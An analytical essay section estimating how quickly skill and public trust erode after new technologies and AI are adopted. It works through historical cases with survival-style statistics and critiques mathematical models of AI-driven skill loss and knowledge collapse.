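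Recovery is easier if some people still practice the old skill or the old method still works. The Naval Academy borrowed teaching materials from the Merchant Marine Academy, the accounting firm hired its former software vendor, and the Dutch went back to paper ballots. Fogbank's engineers succeeded without experienced staff, but it took them about eight years. Having people who know the skill helps little if the institution no longer wants it. Many Dutch adults must still have known long division in 2004, but schools didn't bring it back into lessons.

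### How long each interval lasted

Six cases have dates for both adoption and the first evidence of loss, and five have dates for both the loss or fault and its recognition. These are the intervals in years, rounded where the dates are vague.

| Case | Time to loss | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Poland | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Dengvaxia | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fixed-asset accounting | 8 | |
| Written division | 10 | 7 |
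| Voting computers | 12 | 13 |
| Horizon | 24 | 20 |
| **Median** | **9** | **7** |
| **Range** | **0.3–24** | **1.6–20** |

The median of the six cases is 9 years, halfway between the middle two values of 8 and 10. The accounting firm has no entry for detection lag because nobody knows when its accountants lost the skill.

The median of nine years is a poor forecast for any particular case, because the cases involve different processes. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive within weeks, while the Dutch pupils were a new generation learning different methods. How long it takes to lose trust depends mostly on how long a fault stays hidden and how long the public ignores it.

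Horizon and Dengvaxia are the most dramatic of these cases. Leaving both out doesn't change either median, though it narrows the ranges to 0.3–12 years for time to loss and 3.5–13 years for detection lag. The medians hold partly by luck, because Horizon was slow and Dengvaxia was fast. Without Horizon alone, the median time to loss falls to eight years and the median detection lag to about five. Without Dengvaxia alone, both medians rise to ten years.

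### Cases that are not finished

The main difficulty with recovery times is that several institutions have not fully recovered, or had not when last checked. A plus sign below means recovery took longer than the number shown, if it happened at all.

| Case | Years to recovery |
|---|---|
| Bank runs after Silicon Valley Bank | 0.1 |
| Fixed-asset accounting | 1 |
| Post Office brand | 2+ |
| Philippine vaccine confidence | 3+ |
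| Fogbank | 8 |
| Written division | 12+ |
| Voting computers | 16+ |

These figures count clear improvement as recovery, which favors the accounting firm. The Post Office's interval starts in 2024, when its brand score was lowest, because the public had barely reacted to the 2019 judgment.

The median of the three completed recoveries is one year, but that ignores the four unfinished cases. Statisticians call such cases "censored", and a standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each case for as long as anyone followed it:

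1. All seven cases start out unrecovered. Two recover within a year, which leaves 5/7, or 71 percent.
2. The Post Office and Philippine cases drop out after two and three years, because we don't know how much longer they took.
3. Three cases are left when Fogbank recovers after eight years, so two-thirds of them remain unrecovered. Multiplying 71 percent by two-thirds gives 48 percent.

The share of cases still unrecovered first falls below half at eight years, so the estimated median recovery time is eight years instead of one. Leaving out Horizon and Dengvaxia doesn't change the median. But without Fogbank, the share never falls below 67 percent, so no median can be calculated.

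The median time to loss, nine years, needs the same correction because it includes only cases in which a loss appeared. US rain forecasters had shown no loss after 40 years, and the Japanese endoscopists had shown none after three. Including these two cases raises the median to ten years.

### How many cases ended in a lasting loss

To estimate how often adopting a technology leads to a lasting loss, we also have to count the cases that turned out well. We define a lasting loss as a measured fall in skill or trust that appears within ten years of adoption and is not fully reversed three years after it is recognized. Six cases began at least ten years ago and have enough measurements to judge by this definition.

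Of the six cases, written division and Dengvaxia meet the definition. The accounting firm recovered too quickly to count, and the rain forecasters showed no loss. Trust in the voting computers and the Post Office fell only after the ten-year limit, so both count as "no" even though the losses were serious.

Two out of six is 33 percent, but a sample this small can easily mislead. Laplace's rule allows for this by adding one imaginary case with a loss and one without. If *k* of *n* cases had a lasting loss, the estimated chance for the next case is:

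(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) = (2 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 38 percent

One more case with a lasting loss would raise the estimate to 44 percent, and one without would lower it to 33 percent. Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. On that assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 13 and 66 percent. The six cases therefore rule out little except that lasting losses almost never happen or almost always do.

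Without Horizon and Dengvaxia, one of the four remaining cases has a lasting loss. The estimate falls to 2/6, or 33 percent, and the plausible range widens to 8–66 percent.

Unfinished cases can also bias this count. If the Polish doctors turn out to have a lasting loss, they could be added immediately, but the Japanese center can't count as a "no" until 2031, ten years after it adopted AI. Adding losses as soon as they are found, but other cases only after ten years, would overstate the rate of loss. The count should therefore include only cases that began at least ten years ago, however they turned out.

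### Which cases get recorded

The calculation also treats the six cases as a random sample, but most are known because something went wrong. Suppose 110 organizations adopt a tool and ten lose an important skill. If half of the losses become known, but only one in 20 of the uneventful cases does, researchers will find five of each. Half of the known cases will involve a loss, though the true rate is 9 percent.

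Some uneventful or minor cases are still recorded. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the Coast Guard Academy dropped celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008 and later restored it to its required courses. That change attracted far less attention than the Naval Academy's.

Failures can also stay hidden, which biases the sample in the other direction. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that organizations may be reluctant to admit a loss of skill because it makes them look incompetent. Famous failures probably distort this sample more than hidden ones do, but nobody knows how many losses organizations have hidden.

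Writers may also have little evidence when they classify a famous accident as a case of lost skill. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes skill degradation as a key factor in the crash of Air France 447, though the investigators found a lack of training rather than a loss of skill.

When adoption or loss has no single clear date, the interval between them can vary by decades. The Navy took three years to stop teaching celestial navigation if we count from GPS in 1995 to the end of the Academy's required course in 1998. It took 11 years if we count to the end of fleet training in 2006, and 42 if we also start from the Transit satellites in 1964. Written division only just meets the ten-year limit. If the change in teaching began a year or two before 1987, this case would no longer count as a loss within ten years, and the estimate from Laplace's rule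 would fall from 38 to 25 percent.

Missing baselines matter even more. For celestial navigation, ship-handling, hand-flying and slide rules, the technology's adoption date is known, but nobody tested the same skill before and after. Laplace's rule gives a 58 percent rate of lasting loss if all four were lasting losses (six cases out of ten) and 25 percent if none were (two out of ten).

### The reference-class problem

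Forecasting from past cases is still better than ignoring them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which it calls the "inside view". The alternative, the "outside view", is to set aside most of a project's details and look at how similar projects turned out.

Daniel Kahneman's favorite example of forecasting from similar cases was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that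 the close match was surely a fluke. But the expert's memory had given a much better idea of the likely range than the team's own plan, and the method is only meant to do that.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and uses it to adjust the estimate for the new project. The class has to be large enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project.

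Flyvbjerg's own figures show why choosing a reference class is difficult. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail projects and 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels. A railway bridge belongs to both classes, and its planners can't tell from the data which figure to use. *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) makes the general objection that a forecast depends on what the forecaster counts as similar. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the difficulty also arises for interpretations of probability that don't rely on counting cases, so switching to expert judgment would not avoid it.

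The estimate of lasting loss varies considerably with the choice of class. The last two rows below group skills by how much of the work a tool took over. They also include slide rules and celestial navigation as lasting losses, although nobody tested either skill.

| Cases counted | Lasting losses | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All six measured cases | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| The same, without written division | 1 of 5 | 29% |
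| Tool took over nearly all the work (slide rules, celestial navigation, accounting) | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| People kept working with the tool (rain forecasting) | 0 of 1 | 33% |

Leaving out written division is reasonable, because calculators may have played only a small part in its decline. Grouping tools by how much practice they replaced also makes sense, but that leaves one class with three cases and another with one. With so few cases, estimates from Laplace's rule mostly reflect the two imaginary cases it adds.

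Research on construction projects has far more data but faces the same trade-off. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, found generally positive but mixed results. The method often beat conventional cost estimates, but it did not improve them in a long-term study of a large Danish public project. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have screened out some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. In one study, narrower classes made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because they contained fewer projects.

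New technologies make the choice harder still. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that it is difficult to find a suitable class for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, for example, so one proposal, described by Cantarelli and colleagues, is to compare fusion with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The forecaster then has to judge which kinds of novelty are alike. Anyone comparing AI with the cases here would have to make the same judgment.

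Forecasters can limit their freedom to pick the cases that suit them. One proposal in the review is to assemble a large pool of cases and then select from it by stated criteria. Another is to give more weight to the most similar cases. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once. A hospital group that tested each year how thousands of doctors perform without AI could use this approach, but fifteen cases from navigation, banking and bookkeeping are too few and too different.

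## How fast AI risk models say the losses will come

Fifteen past cases give only a loose idea of how fast AI might erode expertise or trust. Several models of AI risk instead start from a mechanism and work out where it leads. A few include equations, but most of these equations measure time in steps of no fixed length, so they can't be used to predict a date.

### Mechanisms and years

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Employers have to pay workers, who spend the money on things people want. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers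 and states depend less on people. Companies that insist on human oversight lose out to competitors that don't, and companies that grow rich on AI can spend money to influence governments and public opinion. That makes it harder for voters to resist, so people's loss of economic power also weakens their political power.

The argument is about how the loss would happen and doesn't depend on a timetable, but one part of it matters for timing. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, even if AI can't do the work yet. The loss could therefore begin before adoption, whereas in the historical cases the tool nearly always came first.

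The Longterm Wiki is an unfinished online reference on AI risk. Its pages on cascades give 1 to 5 years for individuals to lose expertise, 5 to 15 for institutions and 15 to 40 across generations. They also give a tipping point for trust of 30 to 40 percent.

The ranges for loss of expertise are plausible, but mainly because they are wide. They roughly fit the laboratory experiments on skill decay, the eight years before the Finnish accountants had problems, and the forty-year careers that limit how fast a profession's members are replaced.

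The trust threshold, a level between 30 and 40 percent below which trust keeps falling by itself, fits the evidence badly. Americans' trust in the federal government had dropped below that range by 1980 and did so again in the 1990s, but it rose afterward both times. The American record suggests that any such threshold for trust in government is outside that range.

### Knowledge as a by-product

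*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society that learns as a by-product of people solving their own problems. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns about both, and other doctors benefit from the general part. In the model, AI gives advice about the particular case, so people put less effort into learning. This is sensible for each of them, but society gains less general knowledge.

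In each period, the stock of general knowledge changes like this:

knowledge next period = 1 ÷ [*d* + 1 ÷ (knowledge now + new learning)]

Knowledge here means precision, the inverse of how uncertain people are, and *d* is how much the world changes in a period. What people know gradually goes out of date as new diseases appear and new financial products come onto the market, even though nobody in this model forgets anything.

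General knowledge collapses from any starting point if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds very strongly to its rewards, so that a 1 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by more than 4 percent. If effort responds that strongly but the AI is less accurate, a society that starts with enough knowledge may be able to keep a high level of it. If effort responds less strongly, knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't disappear. Acemoglu and colleagues note that effort probably responds less in medicine, where professional standards require years of training whatever tools are available.

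Each period in the model is a new group of decision makers, and it could last a year or a generation. But the equation does describe the shape of the decline. If the stock of knowledge starts at 1, *d* is 0.1, and all new learning stops, knowledge falls to a half after 10 periods, a quarter after 30 and a tenth after 90. "Collapse" is therefore a slightly misleading word for such a gradual decline. The level at which knowledge eventually settles does drop abruptly, when AI becomes accurate enough that society can no longer sustain a high level of knowledge.

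The basic version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with its role in designing new proteins, an example Acemoglu and colleagues cite. When they extend the model to let AI generate some knowledge without human effort, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero.

Another objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that everyone in the model is alike and makes a single choice about how much to learn, whereas real societies include older experts who spend much of their time passing on and correcting knowledge. They do this for their students or their reputations, so they still have a reason to do it when AI can advise on particular cases. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers past childbearing age, who helped feed children during human evolution.

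Even a small contribution from such people would keep knowledge from falling toward zero. In the example above, society has to learn about 0.11 each period to keep its knowledge at 1. If older experts supplied a tenth of that and everyone else stopped learning, knowledge would settle at about 0.33.

Older experts were once young learners, which weakens the objection. If the doctors who start work this year learn everything with AI, they may have less to pass on when they become the older experts in thirty years. The volunteer reserve of celestial navigators died out in the same way, before the Navy wanted its help. Older experts probably delay a collapse by a few decades, but they prevent it only if someone keeps training their successors. Robbins proposes something similar, with permanent posts for senior practitioners who would check what AI produces in their field.

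### A threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model forgetting directly. They use two equations:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

*H* is how capable people are, from 0 to 1, *D* is the share of their work they delegate to AI, and *K* is how capable the AI is. In the first equation, people learn at a rate *α*, but only from work they still do themselves (1 − *D*), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate *β* in proportion to what they delegate. The small number *ε* lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than the person and when other people are delegating too.

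When *K* is below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes. Either people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no skill left. A society's starting point determines which outcome it reaches.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation. The simulated people ended up with more than 80 percent of full capability when AI capability was below 0.80, 59 percent when it was 0.85, 16 percent when it was 0.90 and 5 percent when it was 0.95. The drop was steepest near 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold.

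The paper measures real AI by dividing its scores by those of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed the simulation's threshold more than three years ago. We can't use that to date the losses, because a step in the simulation could be a week or a year. Exam scores may also be a poor guide to how much of a doctor's or lawyer's job people would hand over.

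The figure of 0.85 also depends heavily on the starting point. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegated about a tenth of their work, so an AI below 0.8 was worse than they were from the first step. Park and colleagues also solved the equations without random variation for people who began at 0.95 and delegated almost nothing. These people kept nearly all their capability at every level of AI capability below 1. Park and colleagues rightly call the threshold a hypothesis.

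At *K* = 1, the skilled outcome is no longer stable, and complete dependence is the only stable outcome left. GPT-4 already scored 1.00 on the medical test in 2023, so the model, taken literally, implies that doctors will inevitably lose all their skill. Calculators have been about as good as people at arithmetic for decades without causing such a loss. Park and colleagues attribute this to scope, since calculators do only about 1 percent of mental tasks, but neither equation includes scope.

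### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. In their supplement, they estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of full capability, even with AI removed. That estimate seems to assume that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the start. But in their equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving it with the same values (*α* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01) gives about 92 steps. Elsewhere, they report a recovery time of about 78 steps for the same *ε*.

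Losing the skill is no quicker. At the simulation's usual forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, people who delegate everything take about 150 steps to lose 99 percent of their skill. The equations can still produce a lasting loss, because people may keep delegating when AI is available. But the equations don't support the claim that skills vanish in a decade and take centuries to return.

The simulated benefits of practice are also smaller than they sound. The abstract reports that requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI left them with 92 percent more capability than the baseline, but this was a rise from only 16 to 31 percent of full capability. Park and colleagues set the threshold for resilience at 50 percent, which people in the simulation reached only when they did 40 percent of tasks themselves.

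### From test results to forgetting rates

If people delegate everything, *D* is 1 and the learning term disappears. Skill then follows a simple curve:

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) × e^(−*βt*)

Park and colleagues estimated *β* from several published studies. Three of their estimates are rates over calendar time, so we can use them to work out how much skill people would lose.

| Source of the rate | *β* | Lost after one year | Lost after five years | Time to lose half |
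|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy with AI | 0.02 per week | 65% | 99% | 8 months |
| Driving with GPS | 0.01 per month | 11% | 45% | 6 years |
| Flying with autopilot | 0.002 per month | 2% | 11% | 29 years |

Under the same equation, losing half a skill can therefore take months or a whole career, depending on the rate. Park and colleagues say their rates differ about 25-fold, but that figure compares a rate per month with a rate per study session. Over a year, the colonoscopy rate is about 43 times the aviation rate. Park and colleagues think the differences reflect how firmly people have learned each skill, but the way they derived the rates is at least as likely an explanation.

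The GPS rate comes from the 13 Montreal drivers. Their GPS use had a correlation of −0.68 with the change in one of their scores, which Park and colleagues treat as consistent with a 30 percent decline over three years. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of a decline. If three drivers lost 1, 2 and 3 percent of their skill, the correlation with GPS use would be the same as if they had lost 10, 20 and 30 percent respectively.

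Park and colleagues base their aviation rate on a study in which 38 percent of airline pilots failed a test. They take this to mean that the pilots had lost about 38 percent of their capability over 240 months, assuming that nearly all of them could once have passed. The study had no earlier test to confirm that assumption.

Even with a baseline, a failure rate doesn't measure how much skill people have lost. If the pass mark is 70 and everyone's score falls from 75 to 69, the failure rate rises from 0 to 100 percent, although scores fell only 8 percent. The result also depends on which mistake counts as failure. The 38 percent matches the six of 16 pilots who flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing. Counting the three who descended too low instead would give a loss of 1 percent a year, and counting the 15 who made any error would give 13 percent.

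The colonoscopy rate at least comes from comparing doctors' work before and after they started using AI. But the patients may have differed, and the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. According to the first equation, that practice should have been rebuilding their skill, but the estimate doesn't account for this. Projecting twelve weeks to a full year also assumes that the decline continues at the same rate, which the three-year Japanese study does not support.

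A fourth rate, 0.047 per session, comes from the high school students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot. These students learned less than the comparison group, which is different from forgetting something they knew. Park and colleagues also say that students with the guided tutor "recovered fully", but those students never showed a loss.

### The fit to school mathematics scores

Park and colleagues test the model mainly on mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. They measure delegation by the share of people online, so the model predicts that pupils will lose skill faster in countries where more people use the internet. With three parameters shared by all countries, the model accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in 102 scores.

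This result is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation in such data is lasting differences between countries. Three shared parameters can't explain why one country scored far above another in 2003, so the model presumably starts each country from its own first score. If so, a forecast of no change might also do quite well.

Park and colleagues prefer their model to separate straight lines for each country because its BIC is lower, at 521 compared with 541. BIC falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. If the 15 starting scores do come from the data, counting them as parameters would add about 69 (15 × ln 102) to the model's BIC, bringing it to about 590, well above that of the straight lines.

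The 2025 PISA results allow a rough check of the model against a year that wasn't used to fit it. The OECD average fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463, according to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*. If the fitted rates are yearly and at least 90 percent of people are online, the model predicts a fall of only about 4 to 6 points.

The decline was faster than predicted, but its timing suggests other causes rather than the start of a collapse. The OECD average fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and then by 17 points in the next four, which included the pandemic school closures. Internet use had been growing for years, so it doesn't explain such a sudden change.

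The results for AI itself are mixed. Qazinform reports that students who didn't use chatbots for schoolwork generally did better in science. But among those who used AI to help them learn, moderate users did slightly better than rare or heavy users. Weaker students may use chatbots more because they need more help.

### Going back to working without AI

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) looks more closely at whether people who rely on AI can go back to working without it. In this model, someone who works alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who uses AI earns a fixed amount *b*, whatever their skill. Skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use, at rates that can differ. From time to time, people compare their earnings with someone else's and tend to copy that person if they earn more.

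If everyone is an expert, AI spreads only when *b* is above 1, meaning that AI-assisted work is worth more than an expert's. Going back is harder. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost all their skill, and one person stops. This person earns nothing at first and improves with practice, but may give up and return to AI at any time. Other people will follow in large enough numbers only if the person's average skill while holding out is worth more than *b*. When earnings have only a slight influence on whom people copy, that average is:

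average skill while holding out = *ρ* ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is twice the relearning rate divided by the rate at which people reconsider how they work. If people reconsider once a week on average and regain skill at a rate of 0.2 a week, *ρ* is 0.4 and the average is 0.29. The population would then go back by itself only if AI-assisted work were worth less than 29 percent of an expert's work. With the stronger influence of earnings in Lambiotte's simulations, the figure is 32 percent, and doubling the relearning rate raises it to 49 percent.

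The formula doesn't include the rate at which skill erodes, because the person who stops using AI has no skill left, whether it took one year or ten to disappear. The rate matters earlier, while many people still have their skills. With *b* at 0.6, a population tips toward complete reliance when about 71 percent of people use AI if skills erode slowly, but when 48 percent do if skills erode four times as fast.

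A temporary advantage can have the same effect. Lambiotte temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. The model's population usually stayed with AI after *b* fell if the advantage had lasted more than about 16 time units, which is about four months if people reconsider weekly. The weekly interval is only an illustration, and Lambiotte didn't fit the model to any data.

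Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one set of simulations, a person's skill had about three times as much influence on the outcome if they worked without AI, because AI users' skills keep eroding until they stop using it. This is a good argument for keeping some people in regular practice instead of relying on former experts who now use AI all day.

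*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related model, which Lambiotte builds on. It does suggest a timescale, citing earlier work which implies that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill within weeks to months. Like the laboratory rates, that is probably too fast for professionals who still practice occasionally.

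Frigerio and colleagues also include a force that works against AI adoption. In their model, as more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and less valuable, which gives some of them a reason to work without it. If this effect is strong enough, AI users and independent workers can coexist. More varied AI output can therefore make reliance on AI harder to reverse. When people seldom change how they work, the population may split into highly skilled independent workers and AI users with little skill of their own, a division that an average can hide.

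In both models, people stop using AI only if they choose to. But an institution can decide for them, as the Finnish firm did when it took away its accountants' software. The models may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for an organization to stop using AI, but they seem more realistic for freelancers or students, whom nobody can order to stop.

Few of the studies of lost skills measured relearning. If Lambiotte is right, researchers who want to know whether a loss is reversible should spend less time on how fast people forget a skill and more on how fast they can relearn it.

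### Better checkers and weaker reserves

Sensible decisions can also leave an organization with too little skill. Gan and Gan reach this result in the model where the organization with the best automated checker does worst when the checker fails.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose training raises the share of errors that staff catch from 50 to 80 percent, and staff see only the errors that the checker misses. If the checker misses 20 of every 100 errors, trained staff catch six more than untrained staff. If a better checker misses only one, they catch 0.3 more on average. The training still costs the same, so a manager who compares costs and benefits will buy less of it. But when the checker breaks down, staff face all 100 errors, and the training would have helped them catch 30 more.

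The managers in Gan and Gan's model already account for fading skills, so the weak reserve doesn't come from complacency, as it did at the Finnish firm, and warning managers about skill loss wouldn't be enough to fix it. They would need a rule setting the minimum share of errors that staff must be able to catch without the checker. In the numerical example, a 50 percent minimum would raise costs by about 15 percent for the organization with the best checker, while those with weaker checkers would already meet it.

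An organization needs a reserve of skill even if it promises to retrain staff after a failure. If staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, the organization has to start with 37 percent more skill than it needs. In the example, the gap between the best-equipped organization and the one with the weakest checker shrinks from more than 50 percentage points to 6 within ten periods, because retraining starts at once. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long a period is and how much harm missed errors do in the meantime.

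### Does AI resemble earlier technologies?

None of these models gives a reliable date, so the historical cases are still the best evidence on speed, if AI is similar enough to the technologies in them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a prominent 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that it is. The essay distinguishes between inventing a better AI method, building useful products from it, and changing how people and organizations work. The last is slow because firms have to redesign jobs and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and hospitals or airlines also have to satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to reorganize production around them.

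The case for expecting faster losses from AI begins with how quickly people have adopted it. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming indicate that Americans took up generative AI faster than they had the personal computer or the internet. By 2025, within about three years of ChatGPT's release, 46 percent of students in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*.

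Both sides can be right because they describe different kinds of adoption. A hospital needs years of reorganization before it can hand its diagnoses over to AI, but a student can already use AI to write an essay. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger evidence that organizations will change slowly than that students will keep learning as before. Never-skilling, where people don't learn a skill in the first place, could start well before employers change how they work.

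Even so, a profession can't lose a skill through turnover faster than its members retire, however quickly it adopts AI. Suppose 2.5 percent of a profession's members retire each year and newcomers replace them. If, from the first year on, every newcomer learns the job with AI and never acquires the old skill, 25 percent of members lack it after ten years. If the share of newcomers who learn this way instead rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over twenty years, about 6 percent lack it after ten. Faster adoption quadruples the loss, but three-quarters of members still learned the old way. They could also lose the skill if they stop practicing.

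A stronger reason to expect a difference is that AI affects many skills at once. Kulveit and colleagues note that people using calculators still had to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do that as well as the arithmetic. Dutch pupils got worse at written division while getting better at estimation, but such trades are harder if a tool can do everything pupils are taught. Park and colleagues explored this with two skills. Total capability rose slightly when AI took over only one skill and people spent the time they saved on the other, but people lost both skills when AI could do both.

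Wide use of AI could also leave fewer people who can work without it. The Finnish firm and the Naval Academy both got help from outsiders who still knew the old way. If those outsiders had relied on the same tool, neither institution would have had anyone to ask. This is a reason to expect institutions to recover expertise more slowly after adopting AI than after adopting earlier tools, even if they lose it no faster.

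AI also keeps improving after people adopt it. A calculator sold in 2000 did arithmetic no better than one sold in 1976, so schools had decades to work out what pupils still needed to learn. Hurricane forecasters have had much less time, because Google DeepMind's Atlantic track forecasts went from slightly better than theirs to much better within about a year. A training program that takes several years to design could easily prepare people for a division of work between people and AI that no longer exists.

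As AI improves, some losses of skill also become less harmful. Where AI becomes as dependable and easy to replace as a calculator, losing the old skill will matter as little as losing the slide rule did. Celestial navigation is a better comparison where many people depend on the same few AI systems, because those systems could all fail at once.
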